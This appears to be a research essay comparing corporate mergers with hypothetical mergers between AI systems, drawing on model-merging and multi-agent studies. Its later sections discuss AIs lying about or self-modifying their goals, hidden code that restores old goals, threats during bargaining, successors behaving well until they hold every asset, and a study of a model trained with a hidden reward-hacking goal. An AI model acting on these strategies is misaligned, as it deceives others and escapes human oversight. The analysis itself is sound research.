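Some problems lasted until December, and fraudsters took advantage of the confusion. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2022). Two regulators then fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

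The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledged that TSB and Sabadell's subsidiary had substantially the same commercial interests. Closer agreement about goals would therefore have done little to prevent the failed migration, while a realistic timetable and a full test might have prevented it. The case shows that integration can go badly wrong without a conflict of interest, though a single case can't establish how often migrations fail.

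### Full integration or autonomy

Instead of moving to Proteo, TSB could have stayed on the Lloyds system until 2024 or had another company run a copy of it, as its contract allowed. The Lloyds system was stable and could handle growth. By staying, TSB would have given up the savings it expected from leaving and the freedom to change its systems when it wanted. It would also have faced the same choice again when the contract ended.

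Most acquirers face a version of this decision. If they leave the target autonomous, they avoid much of the disruption and may keep more of its staff, but they keep paying for duplicate operations and may not spread what one company does well to the other. One acquirer in McKinsey's article judged from the cost per customer that combining the two companies' customer service would gain nothing. The target's staff were less productive, but their innovative web service made up for it. Combining the two operations could have raised productivity and given the acquirer the web service.

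If full integration costs 30 once and saves 8 a year, it pays for itself in just under four years. A one-in-five chance of a failure that costs another 40 raises the expected cost to 38, which takes nearly five years to recover. The longer the merged company is expected to last, the stronger the case for integration. An AI that plans centuries ahead would have good reason to integrate even if doing so used a very large amount of resources up front, as long as integration didn't destroy something it wanted to keep.

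### What two AI systems would have to combine

Assets and information should be the easiest things for two AIs to combine. One AI can give another its passwords, machines and files, much as TSB successfully moved its data, but the receiving system still has to work with them.

Knowledge is harder to combine when the two AIs represent it with different concepts. A neural network's knowledge is spread across millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that make sense only in combination with the rest of that network.

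Two AIs could pool all their resources and knowledge and still disagree about which goals to use them for. They could also agree on a weighted sum of their utility functions without knowing how to build an agent that pursues it.

The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that advanced AIs will hardly need trade or contracts, because they can merge. An AI that masters contract law could copy the relevant parameters to others as easily as a file, giving them years of experience in milliseconds.

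Several commenters doubted that integration would be so easy. One compared it to software, where anyone can copy a function from another project, but making it work in a new program takes a lot of work and the copied code may be unsafe. Another said that copies of one AI may become incompatible if they keep learning separately. The copies could send each other notes instead, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The post's author replied that a summary would usually be enough, since most jobs depend on fairly little local knowledge.

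### Averaging two networks

Engineers already combine neural networks through model merging, which produces one network from the parameters of several without further training. The simplest method is to average the parameters. If a connection has a strength of 0.2 in one of two networks and 0.6 in the other, it has a strength of 0.4 in the merged network.

Averaging usually requires networks that started as copies of the same model. Two networks trained separately from scratch may learn the same things in different places. Suppose each has one neuron that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, but in the opposite order. Averaging them position by position produces two neurons that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. The original networks differed only in where they stored what they had learned, much like the students who had different names for the same pictures. When developers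 instead fine-tune copies of one trained model, training each copy further for a particular purpose, the neurons mostly stay in corresponding places.

Even when models share a starting model, the benefits of merging them tend to be small. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four open language models and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged different selections of these versions and gave the results 16 standard tests. The oldest and simplest of their six methods adds up the changes each version made to the original model. Merging pairs this way brought no improvement over the original on average, while merging all 12 versions improved accuracy by about 1 per cent.

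Two newer methods did worse as the number of merged models grew. One of them reduced accuracy by more than 5 per cent on average when it combined all 12. But the simple method beat the best individual version for three of the four models, so the versions had learned some complementary things.

### Averaging models with different goals

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used averaging to trade one goal against another. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a language model to summarise news, rewarding one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. They then averaged the copies' parameters, varying each copy's share to get a range of compromises.

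The usual alternative is to train a model directly on a weighted sum of the two rewards, which requires a new training run for every pair of weights. Rewarded soups needed only two runs. Across the range of compromises between the rewards, their results were slightly worse than those of direct training for news articles and slightly better for Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues warned that the method depends on a shared pre-trained model and doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. Attempts to make such networks match by rearranging their neurons had by then achieved only moderate success.

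Later research found that the averages can fall well short of the best available compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain why with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at x = 1, y = 1, and the second at x = 3, y = −1. Averaging those two solutions gives x = 2, y = 0, where the average of the two rewards is −3.5. With equal weights on the two rewards, the best point is x = 2, y = −0.6, where the average is −2.6. The best y is closer to the second solution because the second reward is four times as sensitive to errors in y. Averaging the parameters accounts for where each reward is highest, but not for how much it falls away from that point.

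The averaged model isn't even efficient. At x = 2, y = 0, the rewards are −2 and −5, but at x = 1.6, y = −0.25, both are higher, at about −1.92 and −4.21. Two agents that merged by averaging their parameters could therefore miss a change that would benefit both.

Xie and colleagues solve this by training each model on both rewards from the start, one with a 60-40 mix and the other with a 40-60 mix. Averaging these models gives x = 2, y = −0.58, which is almost exactly right. They tested the method on language models using hypervolume, a measure that is larger when a method reaches better combinations of the two rewards.

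| Goals traded against each other | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous answers | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |

Another method that controls the model through its prompt scored 1.23 on the summaries but did much worse on the other two tasks. All these scores come from automatic judges, so people might rank the methods differently. *Merge and Guide* (2025) extends Bone Soup by also steering the merged model as it generates text.

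*RecSoup* (2026), which concerns systems that recommend products or content, has a more optimistic result. It proves that merging can reach every optimal compromise between two models, while a rival method may miss some. But the theorem assumes that the optimal compromises all lie on a straight line between the two models. In Xie and colleagues' example they lie on a curve, and the average misses it.

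The models in this research don't bargain with each other. An engineer chooses the shares, often by trying several and keeping whichever scores best. The models have no fallback and can't refuse, and a model that earned rewards for complete summaries may not want completeness in the way that Dai's AIs want paperclips. So a successful average doesn't show that two agents would have accepted it. A poor average is also weak evidence against value merging, because two AIs could instead train a successor directly on their compromise utility function, as the more compute-intensive method does with rewards.

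### Equal shares, unequal results

Merging two AI models can also destroy most of what one of them contributed. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests even when the user tried to trick it. They then merged the two copies with equal weights, using four standard methods.

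The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 88 per cent for the model trained to refuse. But accuracy at grading harm fell from 77 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent, worse than guessing at random among the four levels.

Training the model to refuse changed its parameters four to five times as much as training it to grade, so refusal dominated the average. Combining utility functions raises a similar problem, since equal weights don't ensure equal influence when the two sides use different scales.

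The refusal model had also trained on far more examples than the grading model, so Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on the same number and merged the two again. Three of the four merging methods still left the merged model unable to grade. The fourth brought grading accuracy back to only 20 per cent, while refusals dropped to 29 per cent, about the same as before any safety training. They tested one small model and one pair of tasks, and always weighted the two models equally, so other combinations may work better.

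Merging can also weaken safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests in which engineers averaged fine-tuned models with the base models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the base model's share increased, though scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests, however, that merging models with different safety training could make the result more robust. It also recommends attacking merged models to find weaknesses that merging may have created.

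The engineers in these experiments could delete a bad merger and start again from the original models, which TSB could not do. AIs that merged could also keep backup copies, but these would be little use if the successor already controlled all the assets and refused to return them.

### Models of different design

Two rival AIs might come from different developers and differ in the number and arrangement of their parameters. Most merging methods wouldn't apply to them because, as *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) points out, earlier methods largely assume that the models share a design or at least have compatible structures.

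In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to merge models of different sizes from the Qwen family. They enlarged the smaller model to match the larger one, mostly by adding parameters set to zero so that its behaviour hardly changed. They then took a weighted average of the two.

For one pair of models, the smaller averaged 70.4 per cent across 16 tests, the larger 74.2 per cent, and the best merged model 75.3 per cent. Cutting down a large model to fit a much smaller one, then mixing in a little of it, raised the small model's average from 54.6 to 57.2 per cent.

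These gains came from very unequal mergers between models from the same family. When Fan and colleagues searched for the best mixture, one model always supplied at least 95 per cent. When the shares were closer to equal, the merged model often stopped working properly. Improvements on some tasks came with losses on others. The result looks more like a large company absorbing a few useful practices from a small one than a merger of equals.

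Engineers can avoid matching parameters by training a new model on the outputs of the old ones, a technique called distillation. This takes more computation, but it is closer to Dai's proposal, in which the two AIs build a third. The successor could have its own design and form its own concepts. But it would learn only what the original AIs' outputs showed during training, so they would have to find ways to demonstrate everything they wanted to pass on.

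### The cost of keeping agents separate

If merging is too difficult, AIs could stay separate and work as a team, like a parent company and an autonomous subsidiary. Researchers have measured the overhead of such teamwork by comparing teams of AI agents with a single agent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of steps. Coordination overhead was 58 per cent when the agents worked without talking to each other, and 515 per cent in teams where a coordinator directed agents that also talked among themselves.

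The effect on performance depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news, and teams with a coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than single agents. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams scored an average of 0.3 per cent lower than single agents.

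Some studies overstate the benefits of teams by comparing several agents with one agent that answers only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and looked for fairer comparisons. In one of them, five agents did better by voting than by debating. A single model answered correctly 67.0 per cent of the time, the five agents reached 71.5 per cent after debating, and a simple vote among their first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7 per cent. Across the studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models that could answer several times or had a similar budget.

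Chance can also make a team look better than it is. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports that equivalent set-ups differed by −3 to +18 percentage points on a customer service test, so a small advantage for one design may be due to chance.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proved that agents who all start with the same information can't gain new information by talking to each other. Agents who each know something different can gain more from discussion, but they often fail to combine what they know. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), researchers divided the information for a task among several agents and compared them with one agent that had all of it. The success rate for two agents was 15 to 49 per cent lower than for the single agent. For teams of 50, it was 80 to 100 per cent lower on the harder tasks.

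Adding agents to a team can increase its total output but lower its efficiency. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other at no cost to themselves. When the researchers doubled the number of agents to 20, most models completed more tasks, but the efficiency of teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent.

Teams can be faster, though. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on a small model answered questions in 7.9 seconds on average, while the same model working alone took 21.8 seconds. Each team member read only a short text, whereas the single agent had to reread its whole history at every step.

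These problems recur with every task, while two AIs would do most of the work of merging only once. *Silo-Bench* suggests that a single successor would have a large advantage over a team if it could hold everything both AIs know. If it can't, it will have to divide its work among copies, and wanting the same outcome won't be enough to make them efficient. The agents in most of these tests shared a task and had little reason to work against each other, yet many coordinated badly. This supports Shah's doubt that differences in values are the main reason large organisations struggle. More capable AIs may coordinate better than the models in these tests, most of which date from 2025 or earlier.

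## Finding out what the other side wants, and trusting the result

Two AIs could build a successor without technical trouble and still make a bad deal if one lied about what it wanted. Each has to learn the other's goals before it can judge a compromise, and then make sure the merged agent will pursue that compromise. Companies face an easier version of this problem, since a buyer mostly needs to know what the target is worth, but buyers can still badly misjudge that.

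### How buyers check what sellers tell them

The owner of a company usually knows more about it than a buyer does, and this can prevent mergers that would benefit both. Suppose a company is worth either 30 or 50 to its owner, and 5 more to the buyer. If the buyer thinks both are equally likely, it will pay at most 45, the average of 35 and 55. An owner whose company is worth 50 will refuse, and the two sides will miss a joint gain of 5.

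Buyers try to learn more about the target through due diligence, in which their accountants and lawyers examine its accounts, contracts and debts before the purchase. They can also ask for warranties, such as a statement in the contract that the accounts are accurate. The seller has to pay compensation if a warranty turns out to be false. Buyers of listed companies rarely get warranties, because thousands of shareholders sell at once and most of them know no more than the public does.

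An acquirer can also protect itself by paying in shares, so that the sellers bear part of any loss. Suppose an acquirer worth 100 buys a target that appears to be worth 50 but is really worth 20. If the acquirer pays 50 in cash, its owners lose 30. If it instead gives the sellers a third of the shares in the merged company, which is worth 120, the sellers receive 40 and the acquirer's owners lose only 20.

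The buyer can also make part of the price depend on later results. A seller who knows the profits are fictitious won't want a payment that depends on them. But the buyer runs the business after the sale and can shift its profits elsewhere. Williamson saw the same problem with promises to let a division keep its earnings.

### HP and Autonomy

In 2011 HP, an American computer maker with annual sales of about $130 billion, bought the British software company Autonomy for about $11.1 billion in cash. HP's profit margins were thin, and its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, wanted to move into software. Autonomy's programs analysed emails, recordings and other material that doesn't fit neatly into a database. Just over a year later, HP wrote down Autonomy's value by $8.8 billion and blamed fraud, according to City AM's *HP wins civil case against UK tech tycoon Mike Lynch*.

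HP sued Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, and its former finance chief, Sushovan Hussain. The trial judge, Hildyard (2022), in *Summary of Conclusions of Mr Justice Hildyard*, found that both men knew the accounts were false. The stock market expected steady growth in software sales, and when these fell short, Autonomy made up the difference in other ways:

- It resold computer hardware, usually at a loss, and included the income in its revenue without disclosing where it came from.
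- It recorded sales to friendly resellers who had not yet found a customer, and whom nobody expected to pay out of their own pockets.
- It bought products it didn't need from companies that then used the money to buy its software.
- It gave customers large discounts on future fees in return for one payment now, and recorded that payment as immediate income from software.

Autonomy's auditor, Deloitte, had approved the accounts. Hildyard concluded that Deloitte either didn't see the full picture of the sales to resellers or preferred to accept reassurance about them.

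HP's due diligence didn't uncover the fraud either. Lynch and Hussain couldn't defend themselves by saying HP should have looked harder, because a victim of fraud can recover its losses even if it could have discovered the truth. The claim would have failed only if HP had actually known. The law firm Goodwin's *Key Issues From a Summary of the Findings in the Claim* (2022) advised buyers and sellers of companies to note this distinction.

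The merger made it harder for HP to claim compensation. The law on false statements to investors makes the company that published them liable. That company was Autonomy, which HP now owned, so HP would in effect have paid any damages itself. HP therefore had Autonomy admit liability to the HP subsidiary that had bought it, and then sue Lynch and Hussain for the cost.

HP claimed about $5 billion and won much less. According to the High Court's *Autonomy Corporation and others v Lynch and another Press Summary* (2025), HP would still have bought Autonomy if it had known the truth, but at £23 a share instead of £25.50. The difference came to £646 million for most of the shares and £51.7 million for those Lynch and Hussain had owned.

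Honest accounts would therefore have lowered the price by about a tenth, whereas HP wrote off nearly four-fifths of it. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the purchase disappointed mainly for reasons other than the accounts. HP had valued the gains from combining the companies at about $7.75 billion, and the judge thought it would have lowered that estimate only slightly if it had known the truth. Better information about a target doesn't correct a buyer's mistake about what the merged company will achieve.

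Legal redress has been slow. The case began in March 2015, and Lynch died in 2024, shortly after an American court cleared him of criminal charges. In 2026 the judge ordered his estate to pay a further $236 million in interest, according to the Law Gazette. *Approved Judgment* (Hildyard, 2026) refused permission to appeal but also blamed HP for prolonging the case with an exaggerated claim that it had not properly analysed. *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal allowed the estate to appeal in August 2026 on four of fourteen grounds. *HP drops bid to remove manager of Mike Lynch's £500m estate* (Young, 2026) puts the estate at little more than half of the £920 million now at stake, so HP may not recover everything even if the appeal fails.

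### Building the successor together

AIs might be able to avoid the question of whether to believe each other. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to prove what code an existing one runs. The method comes from Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, and Dai called it secure joint construction. In a merger, it has three steps:

1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on the exact program their successor will run.
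2. They build the successor in a process that both monitor, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
3. Each AI transfers all its resources to the successor and shuts down.

The last step looks dangerous for whichever AI transfers its resources first. Dai's solution was to write a safeguard into the successor's program. If only one AI has transferred its resources, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have. It pursues the compromise only once both have transferred theirs, so neither AI is worse off for going first.

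An existing AI can show its partner one program and run another. The partner could ask to connect a device that reads the AI's memory, but the AI might have tampered with the connection, or it might replace the program after the inspection. If both AIs watch a new machine being built from its first component, neither has an earlier opportunity to hide something in it, so Dai's claim is plausible to that extent.

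The two AIs also have to understand the program they install. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. But the AIs can choose their program, so they can pick one that comes with a proof of how it will behave.

The AIs would still have to trust the tools and components they build with, and one might know a trick the other has never thought of. One commenter suggested designing the process so that any deviation would help the other side. Another, who had business experience, answered that almost every deal involved some cheating, by a new method each time. The reply was that people needn't design the process, because an AI could devise a very secure one. That may be true of two equally capable AIs, but if one is much more capable, the weaker one can't be sure it has foreseen every trick.

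### Goals that nobody can read

Joint construction lets both AIs verify a program, but they need to verify a goal, which is why Ngo doubts it would work without an explicit utility function. Today's AI systems don't have one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that an AI's behaviour emerges from automated training, which sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from developers writing it line by line as they would with ordinary software.

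If the original AIs are neural networks, neither can read the other's goals to decide what the compromise should include. If the successor is a neural network, both AIs could watch every step of its training and know all its parameters without knowing its goals.

Dai had replied to a similar objection in 2019. He thought AIs could merge their values without writing out their utility functions as formulas. Each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and they could then optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They would probably still have to understand the networks' internals to set the weights, since the two outputs could be on different scales. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that could merge. Ngo doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive, just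 as AI based on hand-written rules has not kept up with neural networks.

Researchers have made some progress in identifying a neural network's goals. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

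The experiment suggests that access to an AI's internals and history helps reveal its goals. But finding one planted goal is far easier than recovering a complete utility function, which includes how much of one thing the AI would give up to get another. A merger needs those tradeoffs to be accurate, because a small error in them can change what the merged agent does with all its resources.

### Lying about goals, and making the lie true

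An AI that can't read its partner's goals has to rely on what the partner reports, and the partner can gain by lying. The two AIs with square-root utilities share a resource equally under Nash's rule when both report honestly. If A pretends that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the one before, the rule gives A two-thirds of the resource instead of half, because that split maximizes the product of the two reported gains.

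Joint construction doesn't prevent an AI from lying about what it wants, because the AI can change itself to fit the lie. In Ngo's example, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim may be false at the time. But if the AI then replaces itself with a version that does get angry, and lets its partner watch the construction, it has proved its claim and strengthened its bargaining position.

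If A really adopts the utility it reported, the merged agent will take gambles on A's behalf that the original A would have disliked. If B does the same, they return to equal shares and the merged agent has the flat frontier of the cake problem, so both have given up part of what they originally wanted and gained nothing.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines this kind of self-modification in general. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) An AI would normally keep its goals, because one whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result. But it may change its goals if it expects the change to serve its old goals better. This usually requires that other agents' behaviour matters to it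 and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

In one of their examples, two agents have to agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. An agent that has changed itself so that it would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, since the other does better with $20 than with nothing. If both agents have made this change, neither gets anything.

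An AI could therefore gain by being the first to commit to demanding an unfair split and prove that it has. Its partner would have to accept the split or lose the deal. But nobody has a reason to make that commitment when dealing with an agent known to reject unfair offers, even if rejecting them means losing the deal. Whether two AIs would accept or reject such offers is an open question in decision theory.

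Dai accepted Ngo's point and concluded that a merger shouldn't be based on the utility functions that AIs report, or even on the ones they currently have. The two sides would need to find out each other's real goals, perhaps from records of how each was trained. A superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess, using simulations and its knowledge of history.

Ngo was not convinced, because AIs that become better at detecting deception also become better at deceiving. Two AIs of similar intelligence may therefore be no better at reading each other than two people are. An AI could study how its partner behaved when the partner was less intelligent, but it would have to tell whether the partner's goals had sincerely changed or the partner had become better at hiding them. Ngo added that AIs able to discover each other's real goals wouldn't need joint construction.

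The last point seems too strong, because knowing what a partner wants today doesn't guarantee what it will do once it controls everything. Joint construction could still provide that guarantee. The rest of Ngo's objection stands, because the AIs would still need another way to find out which goals they should put into the successor.

Another commenter suggested that AIs might develop a way to verifiably reveal their internals if the other side did the same, so their skill at deception would no longer matter. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union left some of each other's spies in place because those spies could report that no attack was coming.

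Not every AI would want this ability. Miller and colleagues describe a defender whose castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the fields if it doesn't know. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the defender. If the defender can lie, the attacker doesn't believe what it says about the castle, so the defender always gets 8. If the defender can't lie, it announces when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the defender averages only 5.

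An AI with something to hide might therefore avoid developing a reliable way to prove its goals. But once other AIs have one, an AI that refuses to use it looks like it is hiding something. This would help honest AIs find each other, as long as the proof can't be faked.

A change of goals can also be genuine but temporary. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could hide a virus near its own code that later restores its old utility function. This matters most for AIs that rewrite themselves instead of building a successor. The changed AI wouldn't want its old goals back, so it would have to search for any virus its earlier self had hidden. Its partners would worry about the same thing and trust it less.

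### Threats before the bargain

An AI can also get more from a merger by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units, both value every unit equally, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose A uses 5 units of its own to build a weapon that would leave B 40 units worse off if they failed to agree. The rule then gives A 70, or 65 after subtracting the 5 used on the weapon. If both build one, they get 50 each again and end up with 45, so together they have wasted 10 units on weapons they never use.

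In one forum discussion, a participant worried that the prospect of a merger would set off this sort of arms race. Another replied that the AIs could skip the race by predicting its outcome and setting the weights accordingly. This would save resources, but an AI that could do a lot of damage would still get more of what it wanted, whether or not it had built anything.

The AIs would also have to agree on the prediction. If A has a secret weapon, it can't prove its strength without giving the secret away. One proposed solution was for B to commit to giving A more if an agreed procedure confirms A's claim. Critics answered that even mentioning a secret advantage helps B prepare for it, and that a neutral judge would need access to everything both sides know, which would practically require building the merged AI before bargaining over it.

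A threat works only if the other side believes it, and after a failed negotiation A may have no reason to spend resources on hurting B. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI could solve this by changing itself so that it wants to carry out its threats. It could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, which would discourage others from trying it. But blackmail is hard to define. An agent that refuses to settle for less than $80 resembles a blackmailer, but it also resembles a café that won't sell a coffee below the listed price, which is ordinary business.

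Companies bargain under laws that forbid the worst threats. An acquirer can threaten to compete harder or to buy a rival instead, but a chief executive who threatened to burn down the target's factories would face arrest. Two AIs powerful enough to ignore the law could make such threats, so how they split the gains from merging could depend much more on which of them can do more harm.

### What happens if the merger disappoints

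Companies that regret a merger have several remedies. HP's board replaced Apotheker soon after the stock market reacted badly to the purchase, and HP later went to court. Merged companies can also separate, and many buyers eventually sell what they bought.

Kraft and Heinz, two American food companies, merged in 2015. In September 2025 the combined company announced that it would split in two. The split wouldn't have restored the original companies, since Kraft's macaroni cheese and Philadelphia cream cheese were to stay with Heinz ketchup. In February 2026, before the split happened, a new chief executive paused the plan to focus on reviving the business. Ten years after the merger, the company could still choose whether to undo it.

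The option to separate after a merger affects how often it makes sense to merge. Suppose a merger gains 10 if it works and loses 30 if it fails, but separating early limits the loss to 5. The merger is then worthwhile on average if the chance of failure is below two-thirds. Without the option to separate, the chance has to be below one-quarter. Companies can therefore be right to attempt mergers that often fail, while AIs that can't undo a merger should be much more selective.

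Two AIs that complete Freeman's procedure cannot undo the merger, because both have shut down and the successor holds everything they owned. HP could at least sue the two people who had misled it, because they still existed separately and had their own money. An AI misled into merging could not make such a claim, since neither it nor the AI that misled it would still exist.

The AIs would probably have no court either, like the last two groups of self-rewriting minds in Dai's message, which had no third party left to trust. Joint construction makes up for this during the merger, because each AI watches the construction itself. But a court can also deal with problems discovered years later, when neither AI is still watching.

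The lack of an exit also makes the agreement binding. If the AIs could take their assets back, one that did worse than it had hoped, for example by losing a lottery over the weights, would be tempted to do so. Once both have shut down, neither can break the agreement or fix the successor if they gave it the wrong goal. The successor wouldn't fix the mistake either, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already has.

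The damage can grow even if the successor does exactly what its makers agreed. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave them with 40 of each product, and surrender with 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then war is worth 40 under their shared goal and surrender is worth 75, so they adopt the third AI's goal. The AI that began as a paperclip maximiser agreed to every step, and it now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

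It could have protected itself by accepting the first change only on condition that no later change would make things worse by the standards of its original goal. But a partner has less reason to trust an AI whose new goals come with this condition, particularly if the condition makes the agreement easier to undo.

The AIs could try to keep some ability to correct mistakes by handing over their assets in stages. If the successor misused the first tenth, they would keep the rest. This would catch honest errors in its design, but a successor with the wrong goals and enough intelligence would behave well until it had received the last tenth. Each of the original AIs could also use any power it kept for correcting the successor to renegotiate the deal, for example by threatening to withhold its remaining assets unless it got better terms.

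## What the record of firms can and cannot show about AI systems

The sceptic argues by analogy from companies, thousands of which have merged, to AI systems, which nobody has yet merged in Dai's sense. The strength of the argument depends on whether the two kinds of merger would fail for the same reasons.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may well be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites this as an analogy that may provide very weak support for its conclusion. Reid listed several similarities but had no reason to think that any of them produces life.

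The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions that rule out arguments like Reid's. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being predicted, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists learned a lot about heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

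These conditions may be slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. He predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods, although he knew of no cause linking it to the other twelve. A sceptic could similarly say that mergers disappoint too often to ignore, even if nobody has settled why.

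Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* offers a test that suits this case better. An analogy supports a prediction if the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the predicted outcome. For example, we can learn about people from a drug trial on mice if the differences between mice and people don't affect how the drug works. Pietsch also discusses John Maynard Keynes's idea that new instances strengthen a conclusion only when they vary the circumstances. The 40,000 deals that Lev and Gu analysed vary in industry, size and date, but people worked in all the companies. Another 40,000 such deals would add little to what we know about mergers between agents that have no employees.

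Pietsch's test requires comparing companies and AIs separately for each cause of merger failure. If a merger failed because executives wanted to run a bigger company, the difference between companies and AIs is relevant, since a single successor AI has no executives. But AIs can also be too optimistic, so the difference may be irrelevant for a merger that failed because both sides overestimated the gains.

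### Hanson and Dai on why coordination fails

How many merger failures carry over to AI systems depends partly on why people find it hard to work together, and Hanson and Dai disagree about that. Commenting on *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Hanson wrote that he found it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination, though he was open to argument. In 2022 he still thought it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system, according to *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*.

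Dai asked what was wrong with the specific mechanism of merging, and quoted Hanson's earlier remark that even parties with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly. The remark puzzled Dai, who thinks most real coordination costs come from differences in values. Dai says large companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone agrees to stop.

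Dai also made a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. AI designers will be able to explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution has produced, and some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people do. Since good coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will look for it. Dai acknowledged that they might have to trade it off against something else they value, but saw no specific reason to expect this.

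Another commenter suggested that, to coordinate, two agents with identical values may still need to know that their values match, that the other is willing to cooperate, and what they would gain. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* makes a related case. A maker of doilies knows that people somewhere want to buy them, but the two sides still have to find each other. Humans evolved to coordinate in small groups that talked face to face, and cheap long-distance communication has since involved them in much larger ones. These information problems can arise even when everyone wants the same things.

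Experiments with current AI systems provide some evidence for Hanson's view. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, wrote 32 tasks that one model could usually solve alone. They divided the information for each task between two copies of the same model, which exchanged messages until one announced an answer. The weakest of the 11 models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone. Copies invented facts that neither had received, didn't ask for what they were missing, failed to combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it.

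Two copies of one model with the same task have little to disagree about, so differences in values probably don't explain these losses. But the losses shrank steadily as the models became more capable, and instructions aimed at the four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the remaining losses. Hanson's remark therefore holds for the models Sun and colleagues tested, but the trend fits Dai's forecast about later models.

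In other experiments it is less clear that the agents' goals matched. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* were told to maximise the whole group's revenue, but sending information to another agent didn't increase the sender's own payoff, and some withheld it. Evidently, agents given the same instruction don't always act on the same goal. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two compatible features to add to one program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as a single agent building both features. They misjudged each other's plans, as Hanson's view would suggest, but they also broke explicit promises. Dai could attribute some of those failures to different goals, since each agent had its own feature to finish.

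### Gradual improvement and hidden copies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people. But he expects this ability to improve gradually, and thinks people will probably hand control of the world to AIs while AIs are only modestly better at it than humans. If so, power would concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. He added that current AIs cannot merge.

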